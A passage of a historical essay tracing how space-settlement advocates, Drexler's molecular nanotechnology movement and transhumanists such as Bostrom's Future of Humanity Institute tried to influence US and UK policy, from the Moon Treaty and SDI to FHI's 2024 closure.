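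The supporters seem to have been right about the wording, because nothing in Article XI forbids mining before the regime exists. Ratiner replied that investors would look at how most governments interpreted the phrase, and the seabed talks gave him good evidence for that. Neither side could point to a company about to mine the Moon. NASA's administrator thought lunar mining was technically feasible but far too expensive, and would have preferred to wait before writing the rules.

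### Settlement through missile defence

Some L5 members hoped that the armed forces would pay for what NASA would not. In May 1976 Keith Henson pointed out in the society's newsletter that solar power satellites could also power lasers for shooting down missiles. He said he was raising the subject "with considerable reluctance", and some readers were angry. By June 1979 he was proposing that the military fund mass drivers and solar sails, which could bring asteroids into Earth orbit to serve as armed "space forts". Carolyn Henson, a former anti-war protester, endorsed space lasers in a 1981 article called "Lase the nukes". *Forces of darkness and light*, in The Space Review, tells this story using research by the historian Peter Westwick.

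Ronald Reagan's election gave them a chance to influence policy. Pournelle had contributed to speeches for Reagan when Reagan was governor of California, and after the 1980 election he assembled a Citizens Advisory Council on National Space Policy, partly with L5's money. It had about 50 members, and 30 of them met at the science fiction writer Larry Niven's house at the end of January 1981, ten days after the inauguration. Those attending included the novelist Robert Heinlein, a former head of NASA, several astronauts, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the weapons physicist Lowell Wood. Drexler and two founders of AI research, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, also came.

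In its first report, the council asked for an industrial park in low orbit by 1988 and a lunar base before the end of the century. It also said that beam weapons in space "may develop into reliable missile defenses". Two years later, in March 1983, Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) followed.

Heinlein was sure that the two events were connected. In a 1985 letter he credited the speech to "endless effort by a mere handful of us". Michaud's chapter *Organizing for Politics* describes some evidence that Pournelle had access. He had complimentary letters from Reagan and from the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, and said that a copy of the first report had gone to a senior Reagan aide within hours. But politicians send complimentary letters to many people, and Keyworth's assistant for space, Victor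 Reis, told Michaud that he did not believe the reports had reached the president.

Westwick's *From the Club of Rome to Star Wars* (2018) examines how space colony enthusiasts mixed with weapons designers and military planners. He found "no contemporary evidence" that the council played a direct policy role. He attributes SDI to advances in lasers, electronics and sensors, worries that a Soviet strike could destroy American missiles, and moral unease about the arms race. McCray also rejects Heinlein's claim, though he grants that the evidence is circumstantial and that White House officials would have had reason to deny taking advice from novelists.

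Westwick does acknowledge that L5 helped the campaign for missile defence get started. Henson's article was one of the earliest public discussions of lasers in space, and another L5 member had written in a 1978 book that such lasers would make missiles "totally obsolete". When the retired general Daniel Graham set up a group to lobby for missile defence in 1981, he hired some of his staff from L5, which had mailing lists and political experience. He called the group High Frontier, after O'Neill's book, though he later said that the shared name was a coincidence.

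None of this got anyone closer to living in space. The SDI organisation spent $26 billion over ten years, nearly as much as O'Neill's first estimate for a whole colony. The money helped advance reusable rockets and inflatable spacecraft, and it paid for Clementine, a mission managed by Nozette that tested missile sensors while looking for resources on the Moon. The government funded the part of the advocates' programme that served its existing aims. The alliance also divided the movement, since many early members had joined hoping that space would be peaceful.

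In his *Conclusion*, Michaud judged that pro-space groups had played no significant part in most major space decisions since 1972, the Moon Treaty being the exception, but that they had made it easier for officials to take far-out ideas, such as using lunar resources, seriously. L5 had meanwhile become more cautious. It put a space station ahead of colonies from 1980, its lobbyists began to dress better, and its literature mentioned colonisation less often.

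### Counting asteroids

Astronomers who warned about asteroids also struggled to be taken seriously, because people laughed at the idea of being killed by one. The astronomers called this the "giggle factor". The first major search for near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth, did not begin until 1973, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*.

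Congress asked NASA to study the danger of asteroid impacts, and a workshop produced NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* in 1992, which took its name from an Arthur C. Clarke novel. *The Spaceguard Survey* estimated that a nearly complete census of the large asteroids that cross Earth's orbit would take several centuries at the existing rate of discovery. A network of telescopes could find up to a thousand a month and finish in about 25 years. The report argued that a search was prudent because a large impact, though extremely unlikely in any given year, would be so destructive.

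Congress had also asked how to deflect or destroy an asteroid. That question went to a separate workshop in January 1992, recorded in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception workshop*. Keeping it separate from the search for asteroids probably helped the astronomers, because a legislator could vote for telescopes without having a view on firing weapons at asteroids.

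In July 1994 astronomers around the world watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, which showed that such collisions still happen. Four years later a House subcommittee held a hearing on asteroids. According to a memo on the hearing, *Asteroids* (1998), the chairman opened by praising Congressman George Brown for his long effort to make the executive branch deal with the issue. Brown had once told an L5 conference that its members were 90% anarchist, and had earlier sponsored a space policy bill that did not pass.

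The astronomer Clark Chapman, one of the witnesses, called impacts a threat to civilisation but assured the committee that "we can still sleep well at night" (Chapman, 1998, *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*). NASA committed itself to cataloguing 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across within ten years. By 2002 astronomers had found more than 600 of an estimated 1,000 (Spaceflight Now, *Perspective on asteroid threat evolving*). Bolden, then NASA's administrator, later told Congress that about 95% had been found (*Prepared Statement By NASA Administrator Bolden at a House Hearing*).

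The goal was attractive partly because anyone could check progress toward it. Astronomers could estimate how many large asteroids existed, so NASA could report each year what share it had found, and a politician who supported the search could expect to see it finished. The search was also cheap, with the United States still spending only $4 million a year on it around 2010, and it would be useful even if it found no dangerous asteroids, because that would be reassuring. O'Neill's backers would have had to spend billions before learning whether a colony could pay for itself.

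But the comparison is imperfect. The asteroid hunters were astronomers asking for more astronomy, so they already had standing with the scientists whom Congress would consult. A comet also helped their case. Even then, a countable goal can go unfunded. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. The National Research Council concluded that NASA could not do it, because the administration had not asked for new money and Congress had not voted any, according to ScienceBlog's *Report examines options for detecting and countering near-Earth objects*. The numerical target made it easy to see that NASA would fall short, but it did not get the telescopes built.

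The programme still survived several changes of government. In 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* recounts that NASA formally took on the job of defending the planet against impacts in 2016, and it now has an office for it. On 26 September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. The asteroid hunters did well on all five signs of influence except perhaps the first, and they did so without a mass movement.

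### What the settlers have now

Settlement advocates made more progress through companies than through Congress. Jim Bennett, an L5 member, helped start the American Rocket Company in 1985. McCray recounts that its motor technology ended up in SpaceShipOne, which made the first privately funded human spaceflight in 2004. Much richer people followed. Elon Musk founded SpaceX to settle Mars, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Blue Origin, wants a trillion people living across the solar system. In 2018 Bezos accepted an award named after O'Neill from the National Space Society, L5's successor.

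Simberg argues in *The Return of the Space Visionaries* that settlement was always likely to need private money, because voters will not keep paying for large numbers of other people to move to space. Dyson calculated in 1978 that the price would have to fall to about $40,000 a person, or roughly $150,000 in 2018 money. Musk has named a similar target, the price of a house. Nobody is close to either figure, but private companies have cut the cost of reaching orbit, which O'Neill's followers never achieved through lobbying.

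Private success has also brought the advocates back into government. President Trump promised in his January 2025 inaugural address to send American astronauts to Mars. In December 2025 the Senate confirmed Jared Isaacman, an entrepreneur who had twice flown to orbit with SpaceX, as head of NASA. The same week Trump signed an order, *Ensuring American Space Superiority*, that called for a return to the Moon by 2028 and the first parts of a permanent lunar outpost by 2030. NASA has hired both SpaceX and Blue Origin to build the landers. The outpost, for a few astronauts, is closer to the lunar base that Pournelle's council wanted by the end of the last century than to O'Neill's town of 10,000.

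## Molecular nanotechnology: the idea funded, its author left out, 1981 to 2006

The US government refused to pay for space colonies, but by 2004 it was spending almost $1 billion a year on nanotechnology. Eric Drexler, the former L5 activist, had made the word famous in the 1980s by promoting machines that would build things atom by atom. The government's programme adopted the word and some of his promises but left out Drexler and the machines.

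### Building with molecules

Drexler was in his mid-twenties and working at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory when the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published his first paper on the subject. *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) began with a limit on chipmaking. Engineers carve circuits out of bulk material, and as the circuits shrink, the graininess of matter causes flaws. Living cells instead build upwards from molecules. For example, the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, has more than 50 protein parts that can assemble themselves in a test tube.

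Drexler proposed to copy the cell in two stages. Engineers would first design new proteins that fit together into simple machines. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and rely on random collisions, but these machines would hold molecules in place and make them react at a chosen spot. Because protein machines need water and moderate temperatures, the first machines would then build a second generation from stiffer materials. The second generation could work at low pressure or in extreme heat, and could make most structures engineers might want.

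The obvious objection to the first stage was that nobody in 1981 could predict how a natural protein folds. Drexler replied that an engineer needs only some proteins that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, 10⁶⁰⁰ would remain. This was a good argument, and by 1988 chemists had designed a small protein from scratch that was far more stable than natural ones of its size, although they still could not predict natural folds. The second stage had weaker support. Drexler argued from analogies with cells and ordinary machines, and said it was hard to imagine a general principle that would rule it out.

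The paper also suggested that such machines could repair frozen tissue, including brains, by examining it layer by layer and working out what it had looked like before freezing. Cryonicists needed a repair technology, and now a respected journal had published a candidate, just as cryobiologists were preparing to exclude them.

*Engines of Creation* took the idea to general readers in 1986. Its first chapter, *Engines of Construction*, opens by pointing out that coal differs from diamonds, and cancer from healthy tissue, in how the atoms are arranged. Drexler called the machines "assemblers" and expected them to build copies of themselves, help people live much longer and help them settle the solar system. He also warned that replicating assemblers could threaten life on Earth. In the worst case, which became known as "grey goo", runaway machines would copy themselves until they had destroyed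 whole ecosystems.

Most of what scientists now call nanotechnology is chemistry and materials science. The US government's definition covers work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, a range in which materials often behave unusually. A chemist who makes a coating out of particles this small is doing nanotechnology by this definition, though no machine puts the particles in place. The first products included sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers.

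### Programmers as patrons

Drexler found most of his support in the software industry. McCray names John Walker, whose company Autodesk sold computer-aided design software, and Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of Lotus, as early donors to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded with Christine Peterson. Walker expected that people who designed molecules would need design software too. Jim Bennett recalled that a typical donor was a programmer who had made two or three million dollars when an employer went public and who gave a few thousand. Peterson thought programmers loved the idea of doing with atoms "what you can do with bits".

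Foresight also tried to win over scientists. Its first conference, in October 1989, had about 150 participants, and Foresight Institute's *1989* lists IBM, Bell Labs and Du Pont among the organisations represented. From 1993 Foresight awarded research prizes named after the physicist Richard Feynman, who had talked in 1959 about building at very small scales.

Drexler made his technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), a book based on his doctoral thesis at MIT. It replaced the swarms of tiny self-copying assemblers, which Drexler had decided were needlessly complicated, with a desktop factory in which fixed machinery would join small parts into larger ones. The Association of American Publishers named *Nanosystems* the year's best book in computer science, even though it was about making things out of molecules. Drexler had standing with programmers, but chemists would have the most say over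 whether the government took the idea seriously.

Politicians were easier to interest. In June 1992 Senator Al Gore, just back from the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, invited Drexler to a hearing on technologies for a sustainable world. Drexler presented nanotechnology as a cleaner, more efficient way to manufacture things. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) describes Gore as enthusiastic and already familiar with Feynman's talk.

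### How the programme was sold

Many scientists were less impressed. One critic told Science magazine in 1991 that "you might as well call it nanoreligion", and the chemist David Jones compared nanotechnology to an exhibit in a freak show. Some complained that Drexler's followers were using up credibility that laboratory researchers had earned. McCray calls such criticism a classic case of boundary work.

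The researchers still wanted to use the word "nanotechnology". Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, recalls that interest in research on small particles, thin coatings and advanced transistors multiplied once the researchers called it by that name. Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, set out in the mid-1990s to turn this kind of research into a national programme without the exaggerated claims. He helped organise a workshop in 1997, chaired a working group of federal agencies, and pitched a programme of about $500 million to the White House in March 1999.

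Congress had reasons to like the plan that were unrelated to assemblers. The Cold War had ended, so scientists needed a new justification for federal money, and economic competition was one. Japan had pledged about $225 million for nanotechnology in 1991. The plan would also fund many small teams in many states, unlike the cancelled Superconducting Supercollider in Texas. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize, told a House subcommittee in June 1999 that this was "intrinsically small science".

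President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at Caltech on 21 January 2000, and that autumn Congress approved about $465 million for its first year. On 3 December 2003, President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised another $3.7 billion over four years. Open Philanthropy conflates the two events and says Bush created the initiative in 2003.

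Clinton paid tribute to Feynman in the speech. Feynman had never done research in the field, and his 1959 talk had been largely forgotten until interest in nanotechnology revived it. But a Nobel laureate was a more respectable founder than Drexler, and officials could cite his talk to promise atom-by-atom construction without mentioning grey goo.

It is hard to say how much the programme owed to Drexler, but he probably affected what was promised, and who was drawn to the field, more than the size of the budget. Smalley, who was one of those drawn in, later wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had been "the trigger event". A 2004 article in The New Atlantis calling for a fair hearing for Drexler's ideas argued that lawmakers thought they were paying for his vision. There is some evidence for this, since Congressman Michael Burgess told the House in November 2003 that the country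 was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". The article's other claim, that nobody would have heard of nanotechnology without Drexler's ideas, is too strong. IBM researchers had won a Nobel Prize in 1986 for a microscope that could image single atoms, and in 1990 two of their colleagues had spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms, so there would have been plenty to tell Congress without him.

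### Drexler against Smalley

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an article in Wired about technologies that might make humans extinct. Self-replicating assemblers were among his main examples, and he urged a halt to research. McCray found no direct evidence that the article affected the vote in Congress that year. But the initiative's backers had seen the public turn against genetically modified food, and they worried that it could turn against them too.

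Smalley replied in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, September 2001), writing that Drexler's robots will "never" arrive. Smalley made two arguments, which Finney (2001) copied out for a mailing list. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. Chemical bonds depend on the position of every atom nearby, so a robot adding one atom must control all its neighbours, with an arm for each. The arms are themselves made of atoms, so they will not fit in the working space, which is about a nanometre across. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem, that an atom would often stick to the arm and not come off.

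Drexler answered in an open letter, and Chemical & Engineering News, a magazine for chemists, printed it with three more letters in December 2003. The full exchange is in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

Drexler first replied that assemblers would have no such fingers. They would guide reactive molecules into position, as enzymes and ribosomes do, while chemical bonds held each molecule's atoms together. The 1981 paper had proposed this, so the fingers argument did not address his proposal. Drexler was partly to blame for the confusion because he had written for general readers about "putting every atom in its place".

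Smalley answered that moving whole molecules would need even more fingers, because there would be more atoms to control. He argued that if the assembler used something like enzymes instead, it would need water, and chemistry in water cannot produce steel, silicon or most other materials of modern industry. He asked Drexler to describe the chemistry that would do an enzyme's job without water.

Drexler had admitted this limit in his 1981 paper and proposed a second generation of machines to get around it. He now wrote that the factories would contain no enzymes and no roaming nanobots. Machinery would bring molecules together at the right place and angle, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Chemists could already make diamond and semiconductors from vapour. If a reaction gave the wrong product, an engineer could change the conditions or make something else.

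Smalley's last letter contained the best objection. He argued that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want, and said he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that would work reliably was anything but "very, very short". Drexler had calculations and computer models but no experiment that could settle this. But a lack of experiments cannot show that assemblers are impossible, which is what Smalley had set out to show. He also wrongly treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as tacit agreement that the idea could not work.

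Later in the letter, Smalley wrote that he had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston and had read the 30 best of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote.

Drexler had always said that the dangers were a reason for the United States and its allies to do more research, and had warned in the open letter that false reassurance would eventually cause a backlash. But many people had heard only about the dangers. By 2003 Drexler had spent a decade proposing factories instead of swarms of nanobots. In 2006 he complained that the nanobot scare came from a misreading of *Engines of Creation*. The complaint was only partly fair, since the book did propose machines that copy themselves. The initiative's backers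 had a further reason to believe Smalley, because if assemblers were impossible, nobody needed to fear the research they were funding.

### The study that Congress reworded

In both letters, Drexler asked for an independent scientific review, and Congress nearly ordered one. An earlier version of the 2003 act called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's newer name for the idea, was technically sound, with a timeline and a research agenda if possible. The final act, as published by govinfo, instead calls for the National Research Council to study the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly". In self-assembly, molecules join up by themselves, as the parts of a ribosome do. Scientists already knew that this worked.

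An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for nanotechnology companies, admitted to a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study, according to The New Atlantis. The group's president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" was responsible. He also said that scientists and Congress had no interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", according to Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*.

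The review still considered Drexler's ideas despite the new wording. Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, notes that the academy's committee asked the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, to present its case that February. According to Drexler, the committee also went through the analysis in *Nanosystems*. In its 2006 report, the committee concluded that the error rates, speed and efficiency of molecular manufacturing systems could be calculated in theory "but not predicted with confidence", and recommended funding experiments. Drexler was delighted that a competent committee had finally looked at the evidence. But the committee had found only that nobody could yet tell whether molecular manufacturing would work, and Drexler had been far more confident in his letters to Smalley.

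### Was it the manners or the claims?

Comparing molecular nanotechnology with cryonics for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser writes that its advocates antagonised chemists, the scientists in the neighbouring field, through early publicity and dismissiveness, and that the chemists then kept them out. The chemists resented seeing an unproven idea get more attention than their own research, and some wrongly suspected that it was also getting a lot of money.

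This fits Drexler's career reasonably well. The journal paper came five years before the popular book, *Engines of Creation*, but it was only four pages long, and *Nanosystems* did not appear until six years after the book. The dismissiveness is clear in Drexler's statement to Smalley that molecular manufacturing could not come from "a collection of uncoordinated science projects", which is roughly how many chemists would have described their own field.

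Later events give some support to the rival explanation that Muehlhauser allowed for, that the claims themselves were too weak. Drexler wrote in 2006 that open hostility had gone out of fashion and that young researchers felt freer to discuss ambitious goals, yet two decades later nobody has built an assembler or a desktop factory. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that set out to design such a factory, says that the first attempt to describe a complete experimental route to one appeared only in 2025. Less hostility would not have supplied the missing chemistry, but it might have got some experiments funded sooner, and people would then have a better idea of whether that chemistry exists.

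Drexler's group showed more of the signs of influence than the cryonicists did, but mostly the early ones. It had attention from 1986 onwards, and it also had access. Drexler appeared before Gore, and Foresight Institute's *Historical Interest* records that his ally Ralph Merkle testified at the same 1999 hearing as Smalley, and Peterson testified to the House in April 2003. None of the group is known to have held a post in the programme, and Drexler says its organisers did not invite a single speaker on molecular manufacturing. The policy text used Drexler's word, and the White House website described building things "on an atom-by-atom basis", but the group's one specific request that got into a bill was removed before Bush signed it. The initiative lasted and grew under presidents of both parties, but the people who had made its name famous did not benefit.

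## Transhumanists: from mailing lists to Oxford and public office, 1988 to today

Transhumanists combined most of the aims of the cryonicists, the space settlers and Drexler into a single programme for changing human nature. The Extropians were the first to organise around that programme. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as an opposite to entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. More had moved to California from Britain and changed his surname from O'Connor as a reminder to "keep moving forward". Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) credits More with the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense.

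The Extropians did not try to sound moderate. Their principles included "boundless expansion" and "spontaneous order", which stood for a strongly libertarian politics. *The Politics of Transhumanism* quotes another, "self-transformation", which covered "biological and neurological augmentation". In 1991 they started an email list, which probably mattered more than the magazine. Members could discuss reviving frozen patients or copying a human mind into a computer without an editor's approval. The regulars included the economist Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience student. Another Swedish student on the list, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, later wrote that the quality varied greatly but the best discussions were well ahead of anything in print.

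In early 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. It welcomed people of any politics and set out to make transhumanism "more mature and academically respectable", without the "cultishness" that critics had seen in earlier groups. The founders issued a short Transhumanist Declaration and a longer list of questions and answers, after more than 50 people had commented on the drafts. The association also started a scholarly journal, the Journal of Transhumanism, which later became the Journal of Evolution and Technology. The association is now called Humanity+, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of transhumanism*.

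The new association changed how the movement presented itself more than what it claimed. *What is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998) presented the movement's ideas as a new paradigm taking shape among "leading computer scientists, neuroscientists, nanotechnologists" and other researchers. But these ideas were as radical as anything in Extropy. Bostrom complained that practically all political thinking took human nature as fixed, and argued that technology would let people change it.

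### Officials and opponents take notice

Transhumanists got their first official opening in 2002, when Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited a report called *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. Roco was the engineer who had organised the American nanotechnology programme, and Bainbridge was a sociologist at the National Science Foundation (NSF) who was sympathetic to transhumanism. The report argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science were merging, and that the combination could make people healthier and more capable. It predicted, among other things, a fast direct connection between brains and machines. Roco's involvement was surprising because he had been cautious about nanotechnology. The report put transhumanist aims into a document with the NSF's name on it, but no programme on the scale of the nanotechnology initiative followed.

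The European Parliament's technology assessment office published a study of human enhancement in 2009. The study found three policies workable for the European Union: cautious support, cautious restriction, and case-by-case decisions. It also proposed a European body to develop ethical guidelines.

Opponents probably did more than either report to make transhumanists known. Bostrom considered Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, perhaps the most prominent "bioconservative", meaning someone who opposes using technology to expand human capacities. The council published a book-length critique of enhancement in 2003. The next year, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, a council member, wrote a magazine article calling transhumanism one of the world's most dangerous ideas.

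These opponents also helped the transhumanists by taking enhancement seriously. Cryobiologists had told the public that cryonics would not work, and Smalley had said the same of assemblers, but Kass and Fukuyama mostly argued that enhancement would be bad for people if it did work. Scholars in the humanities raised another objection, about power. In an overview, Critical Posthumanism asks whose version of "enhancement" people would get, and in whose interest, and says that transhumanists often avoid the question by stressing individual choice.

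### Bostrom changes the subject

In 2002 Bostrom published a paper on existential risks in the association's journal. He defined these as risks that would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. One of his four categories, "crunches", consists of futures in which people survive but can never develop into something beyond human. A world whose inhabitants lived comfortably as ordinary humans forever would therefore count as a catastrophe.

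*Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by Bostrom, argued that transhumanists should care about safety first. The future could contain so many happy lives that every year of delay in reaching it wastes an enormous amount of value, but on the paper's premises, reducing the risk of losing that future entirely matters far more than reaching it sooner. Suppose that a good future would last a billion years. Reaching it ten million years late would lose about 1% of it. Reducing the chance of losing all of it by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding that delay, and worth more if the future would last longer.

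A donation from James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, allowed Bostrom to work on this full-time. Martin gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts that Bostrom heard Martin wanted to fund research on the future, so he made a case to the university's development office. A small part of the money paid for a Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), initially for three years.

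FHI's first major project was on human enhancement. From 2006 to 2008, the European Union paid it to study the ethics of improving human thinking, together with Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. FHI had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, including Sandberg. In his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) admits that they felt strongly constrained to write papers other academics would recognise, and sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. They still held a conference on global catastrophes in 2008. By 2010 they were winding down the enhancement work, and AI became a main subject instead. Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on AI, *Superintelligence*, made FHI famous.

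The book also changed its finances. These are the main sums that Sandberg lists:

| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | The same school's programme on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £0.76 million |
| 2015 | The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology | $1.8 million |
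| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

Amlin wanted research on whether insurers that all used the same catastrophe models might fail together. Open Philanthropy let FHI choose its own topics. FHI, which was part of a philosophy department, had about 40 staff at its peak, including Eric Drexler, whom the nanotechnology programme had left out.

Governments began asking FHI researchers for advice. The British Parliament invited at least eight of them to speak, and Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015. The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* to the UN General Assembly in 2021. That year FHI co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks,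 which a minister praised in a speech. Several junior researchers took secondments in government. FHI clearly had access to government, but its effect on the text of policies is harder to establish, because a quotation in a speech does not commit a government to anything.

### New priorities or a new label?

A sceptic could say that Bostrom had found a way to win support for transhumanism from people who would never have accepted it under that name. Some evidence supports this. The definition of existential risk counts never becoming posthuman as a disaster. In 2005 FHI announced on its website that it would study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". By 2008 it promised only "to bring excellent scholarship to bear on big picture questions for humanity", wording that Sandberg himself calls blander. Many of the same people stayed and remained interested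 in transhumanism. Elise Bohan, an FHI researcher, published a book in 2022 whose subtitle refers to "our transhuman lives", and Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about how people could find meaning once technology has solved their problems.

The dates fit a sincere change better than a search for acceptable terms. Bostrom wrote the paper on existential risk before FHI or its donors existed, and he published it where mainly transhumanists would read it. In the institute's early years, enhancement was the respectable subject, and people seeking acceptance would have stayed with it. Bioethicists already debated it, and the European Union would fund work on it. Research on human extinction was not yet an established field, and Sandberg recalls that many of FHI's topics drew "sneers of derision". He also says that academic and public interest in enhancement was still strong when FHI moved away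 from it, because its likely impact looked small next to that of AI and global catastrophes. Sandberg is hardly neutral, but the grants and publications support his account of the order of events.

Bostrom most likely changed his priorities but kept his long-term hopes. His new subject, preventing extinction, was also much easier for others to support. A member of parliament who finds immortality absurd or repellent can still want to prevent a man-made pandemic. Officials who heard only about preventing extinction may not have known what future some of their advisers wanted to protect, although those advisers had published their views under their own names.

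### The email and the end of the institute

In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a message he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, when he was 23. Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had become a critic, had found the message, and Bostrom had learned that it was about to come out. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, Bostrom had written that he liked "the uncompromisingly objective way". As an example he gave a sentence calling black people "more stupid than whites", and said he thought it was true. He denied disliking black people, and used a racial slur to show how most listeners would take the sentence.

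Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated the "disgusting email" and had apologised for it within a day of sending it. He called it unfair that unequal access to education, food and health care leads to unequal outcomes. He added that whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was outside his expertise. Torres and other critics cited both the email and the new apology as evidence that longtermism had its roots in eugenics, as part of a wider critique of these movements. A former colleague called the apology "insensitive". Oxford suspended Bostrom during an investigation, then told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere.

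The Extropians valued saying shocking things plainly, which did them little harm at the time because few outsiders were reading. Twenty-seven years later, when Bostrom ran an institute that advised governments, the same words damaged the institute.

But FHI was in trouble long before that. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its fundraising and hiring in 2020, so much of Open Philanthropy's largest grant went unspent. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In a farewell statement on its website, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". Staff had invented a unit of bureaucracy, "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant paid into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

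Oxford said only that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted this.

Former insiders make the faculty's case better than the faculty did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once FHI's administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments, and they forgot to cancel a SIM card bought for a guest, which left the faculty to pay the bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Sandberg concedes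 that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics.

The faculty's other big-picture institute, the Global Priorities Institute, outlived FHI. Ough describes it as less zany and "more academically legible". This suggests that FHI's subject was not the main problem. The faculty also wanted papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that might change the world and shielded its researchers from ordinary academic duties so they could pursue them. This probably helped FHI produce original work, but it also left the institute with few friends in the faculty when it needed them.

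The email can't have started the dispute, since the freeze came more than two years earlier, but it may have made the institute harder to save. Staff discussed moving to the physics faculty, joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university, but for much of 2023 their director was forbidden to contact them. FHI's offshoots did better than the institute. Its largest team had already left the university in 2021 and become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, and former staff now work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

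### A coffin-shaped bus and a deputy secretary

Other transhumanists sought political power without going through a university. Zoltan Istvan, a journalist and novelist, ran for US president in 2016 as the candidate of a Transhumanist Party he had founded. He campaigned on defeating death and toured the country in a bus built to look like a coffin, which reporters enjoyed. Istvan was candid about his programme, but he had no realistic chance of winning, and the campaign gained little except attention.

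Jim O'Neill, not to be confused with Gerard O'Neill of the space colonies, got much further with much less publicity. He worked at the US Department of Health and Human Services from 2002 to 2008, then at investment firms linked to the billionaire Peter Thiel. According to Foresight Institute's *Jim ONeill*, he went on to run the SENS Research Foundation, which studies rejuvenation. In June 2025 he became the health department's deputy secretary, second only to Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Dylan Livingston, who heads a longevity lobbying group, was delighted, and told Hamzelou (2025) that O'Neill was "kind of one of us" in *Meet Jim O'Neill, the longevity enthusiast*.

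O'Neill was open about these views. Developments Today's *US Deputy Health Secretary Says Vaccine Schedule Could Change Again*, a machine-written summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that he agreed with all the core tenets of Vitalism, a philosophy that regards death as humanity's central problem. It also reports that ARPA-H, the government's agency for ambitious health research, was putting $170 million over five years into growing organs and had made longevity a central focus.

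Most of the controversy about O'Neill's time in office was about vaccines. In August 2025 he also became acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), after the administration fired the agency's director, Susan Monarez, who had disagreed with Kennedy over vaccines. *NSF May Finally Get a Director. Will Anything Change?* (Quinn, 2026) reports that O'Neill used the post to advance the administration's disputed changes to childhood vaccination advice. Kennedy removed him in February 2026 as part of a reorganisation, according to the University of Washington's *Jay Bhattacharya named acting CDC director*.

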